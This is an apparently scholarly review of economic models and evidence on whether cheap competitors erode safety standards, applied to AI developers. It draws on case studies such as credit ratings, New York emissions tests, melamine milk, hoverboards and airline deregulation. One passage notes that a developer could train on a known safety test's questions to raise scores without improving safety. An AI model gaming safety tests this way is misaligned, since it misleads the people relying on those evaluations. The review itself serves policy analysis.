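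Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies encourages entry but produces "a race to the bottom for safety". Their model supports only part of that phrase. The safety limits are assumptions, and the incumbent never loosens its own in response to the entrant. Average safety falls because users move to a less careful supplier. If scrutiny increases with size, a successful entrant should also face more of it as it grows, but the model covers only whether the entrant can enter the market.

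The model also differs from today's market in how entrants win customers. Its entrant wins by performing better, and there are no prices. Most cheap AI suppliers trail the leaders by months and attract customers partly through low prices. If safety training reduces performance, as the model assumes, these suppliers could also gain an advantage by doing less of it. That advantage shrinks as the safest answer gets closer to the most useful one.

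### Open-weight models as an alternative supplier

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells competing businesses access to its model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies lose reputation or face fines when such accidents happen, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer invests in safety because it can bargain for a share of what the investment is worth to them.

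An open-weight model gives each agency a fallback if bargaining fails. The agencies can therefore insist on lower fees, but the developer's investment in safety does not change. To see why, take a hypothetical case in which the developer's model is worth 100 to each of ten agencies, safety work would raise that to 120, and each agency and the developer split the gains from their deal equally.

| | Fee without the safety work | Fee with it | Developer's gain from ten agencies |
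|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Open-weight alternative worth 70 to each agency | 15 | 25 | 100 |

If the safety work costs 80, the developer does it in both cases. The alternative cuts the developer's fee income by more than half but does not reduce the extra income it gets from being safer. Tsoy finds the same result when the competition comes from rival closed providers or from a company that merely threatens to enter.

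Price pressure is harmless here because the agencies can see the developer's safety investment. The developer invests before the bargaining starts, and the fee reflects how safe the model is. If the agencies could not see the investment, they would not raise their offers to reward it. In Shapiro's setting, by contrast, the firm has already collected a high price when it decides whether to cheat.

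The result also assumes that the agencies use the open-weight model only to bargain and stay with the developer. The developer's safety work is done once and benefits every agency it serves, so the reward for doing it depends on the number of agencies. If four of the ten left, the gain in the example would drop from 100 to 60, and work costing 80 would no longer be worthwhile. The agencies that left would each have to pay for their own work to make the open-weight model safer. Tsoy finds that total investment in safety is generally lower in that case, because the users don't share the benefits of a developer's work.

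Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. The model also assumes that the agencies pay for accidents. If a chatbot harmed a stranger and nobody fined the agency, the agency would not pay to prevent such harm, so the developer could not charge for preventing it. New liability for the developer raises investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on.

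A minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in this economic model, although a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one general developer and one specialist company that adapts its AI model. They find that a weak standard can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Tsoy attributes the difference to their formula for the cost of safety and to the absence of competition among the businesses that use the AI model. Ronnen's encouraging result about minimum standards may therefore not apply to products that one company develops and another adapts.

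### Races between equals

A separate group of models concerns companies that compete to be first. It goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams try to build the first advanced AI. A team that skimps on safety works faster, so a large reward for winning weakens each team's reason to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* also found that the danger can increase when the teams know more about one another's progress.

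*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when two identical companies release products that may be unsafe. Each company can release its product immediately, or test it for one period and then release it if the test finds nothing wrong. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one after one period. If a company releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other company enters.

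The simplest case has a perfect test and two products so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Suppose the chance that they are unsafe is 52%. A safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market, an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and the first company to release keeps 75% of the market. Each company's expected profit is then:

| | Other company waits | Other company releases now |
|---|---|---|
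| Company waits | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Company releases now | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Releasing now is better for each company whatever the other does, so both release and earn 0.22. If both had waited, they would have earned 0.24, and the test would have caught an unsafe product before it reached anyone. With a smaller first-mover share of 55%, a company would wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it expected the other to release. Both could then still release early because each fears that the other will. At 53%, each company waits whatever the other does.

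Less reliable tests can lead to the opposite outcome. Because the products are similar, each company can learn about its own by watching its competitor's, so both may hold back and hope that the other releases first. In the main calculations of Choi and colleagues, for a given first-mover advantage, companies release too early when the risk is fairly low. At higher risk, there is too little early release, and once the chance of an unsafe product exceeds about 73%, neither company would release early even if they coordinated.

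"Too little" here means less than would maximise the two companies' combined profits. When an accident would do enough harm to the public, and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off if both companies wait, so their hesitation is not a safety problem. The assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product also fails for open-weight models. A developer that cannot withdraw its product learns about the danger too late to act on it, so it gains less from releasing early. This is a reason for caution only to the extent that the developer would have to pay for the harm.

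*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of research instead of a single release. Identical labs pass through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Surviving labs compete for a commercial prize, and those that finish early have better odds of winning it.

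The model compares how much safety each extra month of delay must buy before the labs accept it. If the labs chose a common pace to maximise their joint value, they would accept another month as long as it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least the monthly discount rate, *r*. A lab choosing alone requires a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second is the advantage it would give up to its competitors. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times what the labs would require together.

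In Gan's model, racing labs complete the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set how strongly the labs compete so that they would race at that speed. The model estimates only how much a common rule would change these figures. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, the labs would no longer choose the assumed racing speed.

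In the model, more competitors make the race faster. Two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the maximum allowed. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes related work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. As Gan summarises it, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

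Full sharing has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry closer to danger, so a lab that sped up would face the full consequences too. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Publishing a model's weights shares much less. Developers release weights late and keep much of their research private, and a competitor who downloads the weights does not learn everything about how they were produced. Any delay gives the leader a head start, which brings back part of the race.

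In this model, every lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety work, so the results concern how fast labs race rather than whether they cut testing. To judge what the audits in a White House accord might achieve, Gan raises the share to 25% for all three labs. The labs respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ in their assumptions about what buyers know, who suffers from an accident and what kind of competitor enters the market. Only some include a follower that is cheaper or has fewer resources than the leader.

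| Model | What buyers know about safety | Who bears the harm | Low-cost follower? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler; Shapiro | Nothing until after they buy | Buyers | Yes, if the price pressure comes from one | Quality falls if the price drops too low |
| Shaked and Sutton | They see it | Buyers | Yes, a lower-quality firm | Cheap and premium tiers |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | They choose on performance alone | The company, through its reputation | Partly: it has less data, but there are no prices | Users move to a less careful company |
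| Tsoy | They see it before agreeing a fee | Business customers | Yes, an open-weight alternative | Lower fees, same investment by the developer |
| Choi and colleagues | It does not affect their choice before release | Society, and the company through liability | No, two equal companies | Early release, or too much waiting |
| Gan | It plays no part | All the labs | No, equal labs | Faster research |

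The claim that competition makes AI companies careless most often rests on race models, but neither of the two recent ones includes a low-priced follower. Adding one could slow the race, because a company that can quickly copy the leader's product and sell it for less makes being first less valuable. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight AI partly for this reason. In their two-company example, a first-mover share of 75% leads to early release, while a share of 53% does not. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of industry value, from 50% to 25%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But the follower would have to reduce the winner's reward by a larger proportion than everyone else's. If it reduced them all in the same proportion, the labs would race exactly as before.

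A follower that has nearly caught up, however, becomes one more contender for first place, and going from two contenders to three speeds up the race in Gan's model considerably. The same entrant could therefore reduce the pressure on a leader's release dates when it is a year behind and increase that pressure when it is a few weeks behind. How far behind the entrants are may matter more for release dates than how cheap they are.

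Different safety practices also call for different models. Tsoy's model is the most relevant to the reliability of business chatbots, since customers suffer from the errors and can test for many of them. It gives little reason to expect a developer to cut back on reliability merely because fees have fallen. The reputation condition is closer to weapons testing, which customers cannot observe, but it overstates their willingness to leave. The theory predicts too little weapons testing with or without cheap entrants, unless someone other than the customer can detect and penalise cuts.

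None of these models includes every feature of the AI case. A model that did would show a leading developer choosing how much to do of the safety work that outsiders can't easily see, while a cheaper follower took some of its customers and gradually improved. Its prediction would depend on how much profit the developer still expected to make, how likely outsiders were to discover a cut in that work, and what the developer would lose if they did. Other industries have had all of these features for decades, so their records give some idea of which effect tends to be larger.

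## Statistical studies of entry in other industries

Economists can rarely run experiments on the entry of new competitors, so they usually compare industries, towns or years that had new competitors with those that did not, then try to rule out other reasons for the difference. In credit rating, one of the best-studied cases, the incumbents' ratings seem to have become less accurate as one new agency grew and more accurate after another arrived.

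A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to D, that an agency gives a borrower for how likely it is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only "investment-grade" bonds (those rated BBB− or higher), so a borrower just below that line badly wants a better grade. Investors find out slowly whether an agency was right, because many bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before the final repayment. An AI developer's customers have the same difficulty judging its safety tests.

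### Fitch and the incumbents' ratings

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until a much smaller agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share of ratings rose from 9% to 28% in one group of retailers, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

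Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this unevenness to compare the incumbents' ratings where Fitch had a large share with those where it had a small one. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

The incumbents' ratings rose with Fitch's share. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate dropped to one in nine once Becker and Milbourn allowed for differences between companies. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a good rating.

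The grades also became worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones, and without this the higher grades would have done little harm. Where Fitch issued about 13% of the ratings, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch issued about 31%. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded also weakened by about a third.

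Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing or profits were growing. They also predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share alone, which later events could not have influenced, and still found the effect on ratings. But the size of that estimate varied so much that they relied only on its direction. The default figures are based on just 186 defaults, 40 of them by investment-grade companies.

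The finding is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings.

If Becker and Milbourn are right, the reputation condition is a likely explanation, because a competitor reduces the future profits that make honesty worthwhile. Moody's revenue grew about fivefold between 1997 and 2007, which seems to count against this explanation because the agency had more to lose from a bad reputation. Becker and Milbourn answer that a bigger market also increases what an agency can earn by pleasing borrowers. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, whose market is growing quickly. Growth makes the fixed cost of testing easier to afford, but it also raises the reward for skipping tests and releasing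 a model early.

Their data exclude structured finance, the bundles of mortgages and other loans whose ratings failed badly in the 2008 crisis. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* covers agencies that entered that business after the crisis. It reports that the entrants gave higher ratings than the incumbents, and offers what it calls suggestive evidence that the incumbents became more generous as the entrants gained share.

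### Entrants that raised the standard

For decades, A.M. Best was almost the only company that rated insurers. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s, and its full ratings of property and liability insurers grew from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade. In *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that S&P required a lower chance of insolvency than A.M. Best did for a similar grade.

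Their explanation is based on the fact that each letter grade covers a range of financial strength. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer that scores between 60 and 80, and the scores are evenly spread. Customers who see only the A will assume a score of 70. An insurer that scores 78 is therefore underrated and would pay for a second rating that sets it apart. If S&P gives an A only to insurers above 75, customers will assume a score of about 77.5 for those that have both. If S&P's standard were laxer than A.M. Best's, its A would give customers no new information about these insurers, so none of them would buy it. Consistent with this explanation, the data showed that the stronger insurers within each A.M. Best grade were the ones that went to S&P.

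Doherty and colleagues add that A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information, but their main tests concern the entrant's standards. S&P was also an unusual entrant because it already had a valuable reputation in bond ratings, which lax insurance ratings could have damaged. Few cheap newcomers have a similar reputation to protect.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, studied how S&P reacted to Egan-Jones, a smaller newcomer whose ratings were paid for by investors. Xia compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, and checked S&P's ratings against a separate estimate of each company's chance of default. The data included 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to a 2014 CFA Institute summary published under the same title.

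After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that its downgrades contained more new information. Their reaction to upgrades did not clearly change.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. If it tended to start covering a company when trouble was becoming visible, S&P might have grown more alert then anyway. Xia used three further tests to address this. S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, which makes general alertness a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

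### Who pays for the check

Fitch and Egan-Jones threatened S&P in different ways. Borrowers paid Fitch and preferred high ratings, so S&P risked losing customers to Fitch if it was strict. Egan-Jones was paid by investors rather than borrowers, so S&P could not protect its income from this rival by rating generously. Investors relied on Egan-Jones to warn them of trouble, and when it did so before S&P, S&P looked slow or biased. Xia concludes that competition from Egan-Jones made S&P more concerned about its reputation.

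A borrower that wanted to punish S&P or Moody's had fewer options than this account implies. Both agencies rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so refusing to pay would not remove a bad rating.

The insurance case shows that who pays is only part of the explanation. Insurers paid S&P, just as borrowers paid Fitch, yet S&P entered with stricter standards. Insurers wanted a grade that their own customers would believe. Companies that buy insurance usually insist on a highly rated insurer, and many brokers will not recommend one that A.M. Best rates below A−. Households are less concerned with ratings, partly because state funds protect them if their insurer fails. A company that pays for a check on itself will therefore want a strict one if its customers would otherwise leave, and customers care most when they would bear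 the loss.

Payment by investors does not guarantee a better rating either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that borrowers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. A newcomer can apparently make an incumbent more careful without being better at the job, as long as it is willing to publish bad news that the incumbent has missed or played down.

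Evidence on government debt ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another entrant, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so the incumbents moved away from its standards in this case. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

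Investor-paid ratings are rare, even if they have this useful effect. Agencies originally charged investors, but switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let subscribers share the ratings with non-subscribers. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that this kind of free-riding still helps to stop investor-paid agencies from displacing issuer-paid ones, even when the investor-paid ratings are more accurate.

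AI developers mostly test their own models or choose the outside testers. A tester that depends on developers for its fees is in Fitch's position, because a developer that dislikes strict results can hire someone else next time. If insurers, large customers or governments paid for tests instead, the tester would be more like Egan-Jones. These buyers would have the same free-rider problem, since one buyer's test results are useful to every other buyer, but a government can avoid it by paying out of taxes.

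### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State must take their cars to a private garage for an emissions test. Almost all of them want the car to pass, and the pollution from a dirty car harms other people. The garage also has a reason to be lenient, because it hopes to sell the owner repairs for years. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

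In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates for similar cars at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Because the average pass rate was 93%, this means roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first competitor had about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. That is a small fraction of all tests, but the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about 20% of emissions, so a small number of wrongful passes can add a lot of pollution.

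A higher pass rate does not prove cheating. Several comparisons make it the most likely explanation, though:

- Nearby competitors made no garage more lenient if it tested only its own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so had no customers to lose.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000 but hardly at all for newer ones. The rules for the older cars made it easier for a mechanic to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer.
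- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Competition made both new and established garages more lenient, but new garages reacted about four times as strongly. With no competitors nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's. The gap closed as the number of competitors rose, and new garages became the more lenient group only where there were about five or more, which was true for just 6% of garages. The estimates therefore suggest a more limited effect than Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead the "race to the bottom", since new garages were stricter in most places.

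Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. The state also fixes the price of a test, and leniency might matter less in markets where businesses can attract customers by charging less. State audits did not eliminate lenient testing. In 2010, officials audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Mortgage lenders and supermarkets

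Mortgage applicants with weak finances also prefer a lenient supplier. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2008) studied lending in different parts of the United States before the financial crisis. Lending standards fell further where credit and house prices had risen faster, and the entry of large new lenders triggered declines. Standards also fell further where lenders sold more of their loans to investors, who then bore the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

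The effect of entry is hard to separate from that of the lending boom, because new lenders have most reason to go where lending is growing. In a later draft, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that new lenders contributed to the decline in lending standards even after allowing for house prices and loan sales. In the version published in 2012, they emphasized demand for credit. Where demand grew faster, lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants and gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

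An area's average lending standards can also fall through a mix effect, in which newcomers approve loans that established lenders still refuse. Rejection rates at the established lenders are better evidence of a response effect, if their applicants stay much the same. If the riskiest applicants all go to the newcomers, an established lender will reject fewer people without having relaxed its rules.

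Supermarket shoppers, by contrast, reward stores for higher quality. David Matsa's *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) measures quality by how often a store runs out of the goods it normally sells. Matsa used records collected for the US consumer price index, which show when an item was missing from the shelf. Competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large supermarket chains by about a third.

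Walmart is the kind of low-price entrant that disruption theory describes, and the incumbents responded by improving. A store with an empty shelf loses a sale that day, and after a few empty shelves the customer may switch stores for good. As with the garages, the comparison is less certain because Walmart chose where to open. The result also does not hold for every kind of business. Bennett and colleagues cite work showing that car dealers with more competitors kept more stock, but also studies that found the opposite for factories and other retailers.

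### Applying the results to AI

In most of these cases, competition moved a standard towards what the paying customer wanted and could notice.

| Newcomer or competitor | Who pays | What the payer wants | Change in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Borrowers | High grades | Incumbents' ratings became less informative (disputed) |
| S&P in insurance | Insurers | A grade their customers trust | The entrant was stricter |
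| Egan-Jones | Investors | Warning of trouble | S&P's ratings became more informative |
| Nearby garages | Car owners | A pass | Garages passed more cars |
| New mortgage lenders | Borrowers | A loan | Lending standards fell |
| Walmart | Shoppers | Low prices and full shelves | Supermarkets ran out of goods less often |

An AI developer's customers want some safety practices and dislike others. A business that uses a coding assistant doesn't want it to delete files, so competition should improve that kind of safety, as it improved the stocking of supermarket shelves. A user whose request the model refuses is more like the owner of a polluting car, and can try another AI model within minutes. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons don't closely match any of the cases, and competition would affect them mainly through the developer's budget and release schedule.

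Few of the newcomers won business mainly by charging less. Walmart did, but Becker and Milbourn had no data on Fitch's fees, and New York's garages all had to charge the price set by the state. The studies are therefore better evidence about competition in general than about low-cost entry.

These studies also had many more firms or markets to compare than a study of AI would. Bennett and colleagues compared thousands of garages, and Becker and Milbourn compared 24 industries in which Fitch grew at different speeds. There are only a few frontier incumbents, and they face the same entrants almost everywhere at once. If all of them shortened their tests in the same year, researchers would have no unaffected group from which to estimate what the incumbents would have done without the entrants.

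Safety standards are also hard to compare over time because AI products change quickly. An A credit rating is supposed to mean the same thing from one year to the next, so Becker and Milbourn could treat rising grades as a sign of less reliable ratings. AI developers replace their models within months, and a more capable model may need tests that did not exist for the previous one. A developer that spends the same number of days on testing as it did two years ago may have lowered its standard or found quicker ways to test.

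The worst harms from AI would also be too rare to study statistically. Even with 186 defaults, Becker and Milbourn had limited power to judge how well ratings predicted them, and researchers who study airline accidents have similarly few cases. Researchers who study AI therefore have to measure precautions instead of disasters, and assume that the precautions work. The severity of the harms also changes a company's incentives. A garage that wrongly passes a car risks its licence, while a single catastrophe could ruin an AI developer, which gives the developer a stronger reason to be careful. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if a catastrophe would do far more damage than that, even the risk of ruin is too weak an incentive.

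## Case histories of infant milk, hoverboards, airlines and cars

Studies of many firms give average effects but rarely explain how people discovered that a cheap product was unsafe or who put a stop to it. Four case histories give more of that detail. Babies in China drank contaminated milk, hoverboards caught fire, a fast-growing American airline had a crash that killed everyone on board, and the first Chinese cars in Europe crumpled in crash tests.

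People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. A cheap entrant whose product is safe from the start rarely makes the news, so the cases cannot show how often low-price competition makes products more dangerous. They may also make recovery look easier than it usually is, because officials and retailers acted after harm that nobody could ignore. A slow decline without a visible disaster could go on for years. The airline evidence is least affected by this problem, because researchers have counted accidents at dozens of carriers, including many that never had a fatal crash.

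### Infant milk in China

In September 2008, news reports revealed that thousands of Chinese infants had fallen ill after drinking formula that contained melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. The melamine gave them kidney stones and other kidney problems. IRGC's *Emerging risks Melamine* (2018), a case study from a risk-research centre in Switzerland, reports at least six deaths, 51,900 hospital admissions and about 294,000 illnesses across China, Taiwan, Macau and Hong Kong.

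The fraud exploited a weakness in the test for protein. Because protein contains nitrogen, inspectors estimated the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by about 6.4, the usual factor for milk. Melamine is 67% nitrogen, so one gram of it counts as more than four grams of protein. Suppose a producer adds a quarter of a litre of water to a litre of milk that contains 30 grams of protein. This gives the producer 25% more to sell, but the mixture needs another 7.5 grams of protein to match the original concentration. Less than two grams of melamine would make up the difference on the test.

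The worst contamination was in formula from Sanlu, which Northwest Asian Weekly (2008) describes as the market leader in the budget segment. Government inspectors then found the same problem, to a lesser degree, at 21 other companies, including Mengniu and Yili. Dairy Foods' *Chinese milk scandal broadens* (2008) reports that tests found melamine in milk from three leading dairies.

Sanlu's milk was cheap, but the company was not a new entrant. Down To Earth's *Tainted milk* (2008) calls it China's leading dairy company and reports, citing Chinese state television, that it had received complaints in December 2007 and had not acted on them.

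Weak inspection explains more of the infant milk case than low prices do. Watering milk is profitable at any price, and the contamination reached too many companies to be explained by one budget brand's thin margins. Price pressure may well have made the fraud more tempting, since a company that sells cheap formula needs cheap milk, but a test for melamine would have exposed it regardless of the price of milk. Inspectors also had some warning, because melamine in pet food had caused kidney failure in American animals the year before.

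Competition probably made the weak test more harmful. Honest suppliers' milk cost more to produce and scored no better, so any dairy that chose suppliers by price and protein score would have favoured the cheats. This is worse than an ordinary market for lemons, because the bad product passes an official test. A dairy that trusted the test, as everyone else did, could sell contaminated formula without lowering any of its own standards.

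According to the Los Angeles Times' *Infant milk powder is latest worry in China*, standards for the domestic market were far lower than those for exports. Despite the stricter demands of customers abroad, food adulterated with melamine reached other countries.

Afterwards, a World Health Organization official told the American broadcaster VOA that most of what remained on Chinese shelves came from safe sources, and that China was importing more foreign products, which had also passed tests. The official expected trust to return slowly. Parents who switched to imported brands generally paid more, and the higher price may help protect quality, as it does in Shapiro's model. Families who could not afford imports still depended on the inspectors.

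AI safety tests can fail in a similar way. If a developer trains a model on the kinds of questions in a well-known test, the model's score can rise without it becoming safer on other questions. A careless developer could then score as well as a careful one.

### Hoverboards

Hoverboards, self-balancing electric boards with two wheels, became a popular gift in the United States in late 2015. Many little-known brands sold boards made in China, and no safety standard covered the complete machine. On 6 July 2016, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the recall of about 501,000 hoverboards. Its recall notice, *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), warned that the lithium-ion battery packs could overheat, catch fire or explode.

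Customers had little chance of spotting a dangerous board. News On 6 (2016) reported at least 99 incidents among the recalled boards, or about one for every 5,000 sold. Almost every buyer of a board from a faulty batch would therefore have been satisfied with it, and only someone who collected reports from the whole country could see the pattern. Price was a poor guide too, since the recalled boards had cost from $350 to $900, according to CPSC data.

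Retailers acted before the recall. Amazon stopped selling many models in December 2015. Early in 2016, UL, a private American testing company, introduced UL 2272, a standard that covers the battery, charger and drive circuits as one system. Its tests include overcharging and short-circuiting the battery. In February, the CPSC warned manufacturers, importers and retailers that boards that did not meet the standard posed an unreasonable risk of fire, and that officials could seize them at the border. UL 2272 was nominally voluntary, but a company that ignored it now risked losing access to the American market. Ninebot received the first certificate in May, according to Fox News.

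Some suppliers moved quickly from uncertified boards to certified ones. Swagway did so in about a year. It had sold more than half of the recalled boards, about 267,000, and had received 42 reports of battery trouble. According to CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self Balancing Scooters Hoverboards* (2016), owners could get a repair or a credit towards one of the company's newer, certified models.

Other suppliers went out of business. Hoverboard LLC recalled about 70,000 boards and has since closed, so no remedy is available to owners, according to CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). The reputation condition assumes that the seller hopes to stay in business for years. A small importer that expects to sell one popular product for a season has much less to lose from a bad reputation, and may have no money left when customers ask for compensation.

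Razor, an established company known for its kick scooters, also took part in the recall, with about 28,000 boards that lacked UL certification, according to CPSC's *Razor Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). Razor had not skipped a check that its competitors were passing, because UL issued its first hoverboard certificate only at the end of the period when the recalled boards were on sale. The recall therefore does not show an incumbent lowering its standards to keep up with cheap newcomers, since the market had started without a standard.

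The recall notices do not show how many fires the standard prevented, and UL 2272 dealt with only part of the danger. Fox News reported a CPSC estimate that falls from hoverboards had led to roughly 7,200 emergency-room visits in less than a year, so falls hurt far more people than fires did. But a laboratory can certify a battery, and it was the fires that had alarmed retailers. AI developers and governments could similarly set standards for the risks that are easiest to test or that have caused the most alarm.

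### American airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these controls, and new airlines entered with low fares. The safety rules remained, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce them. The American experience is therefore a test of price competition under continued safety regulation. AI developers were not under such regulation when cheap models arrived.

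Flying kept getting safer. *Fear of Flying* (Rose 1991), a review of the early research, found that accident rates after 1978 closely followed the downward trend of 1955 to 1977, although they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established carriers' accidents per million departures fell by 54%. Accidents that started with an equipment failure fell by 71%, which is evidence against the idea that these airlines were cutting back on maintenance to match the newcomers' fares.

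The improvement has lasted. Worldwide, the risk of death was 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, according to Fortune (2025), and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. It also fell in each of the decades in between, according to MIT News. Better aircraft and air traffic control account for some of this, and the risk might have fallen even faster without competition, so the trend alone cannot prove that competition did no harm.

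Newcomers did make the average worse at first. Rose cites work by Barnett and Higgins on passengers' risk of death per flight on domestic jets:

| Carriers | Period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established carriers | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| 19 new carriers | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

These figures imply that the new carriers, with about 5% of flights, raised the average risk by about 60%. This is a large mix effect, and it occurred while the incumbents were becoming much safer. But only three of the 19 newcomers had a fatal accident, and each had one, so chance could easily have changed the result. When researchers counted all accidents, not just fatal ones, most found newcomers no worse than established carriers, and one study put the newcomers' accident rate at about half that of established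 carriers.

Cheap supply can also improve average safety if it replaces something more dangerous. After deregulation, small propeller airlines took over many jet routes to small towns. Rose reports a risk of 0.87 deaths per million trips on the larger of these airlines, 0.60 on the jets, and between 1.9 and 2.3 for people who drove instead. The change therefore made travel riskier for passengers who had flown by jet and safer for those who had driven. The mix effect of cheap AI models likewise depends partly on what their users would otherwise have used.

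#### Profits and safety

Low fares could still have made flying less safe by reducing airlines' profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

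Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average to check whether good managers were simply better at both making money and avoiding accidents. The link between low profits and accidents became stronger in this comparison. An airline tended to have more accidents after its own less profitable years, which suggests that low profits were at least part of the cause.

The link was clearest for the smaller airlines in the study. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, meaning dangerous events short of an accident. For the largest airlines, Rose found no clear relation between profits and accidents. These airlines may have had easier access to money in bad years, or the FAA may have watched them more closely. If AI is similar, falling prices would threaten safety work at small developers before threatening it at OpenAI or Google.

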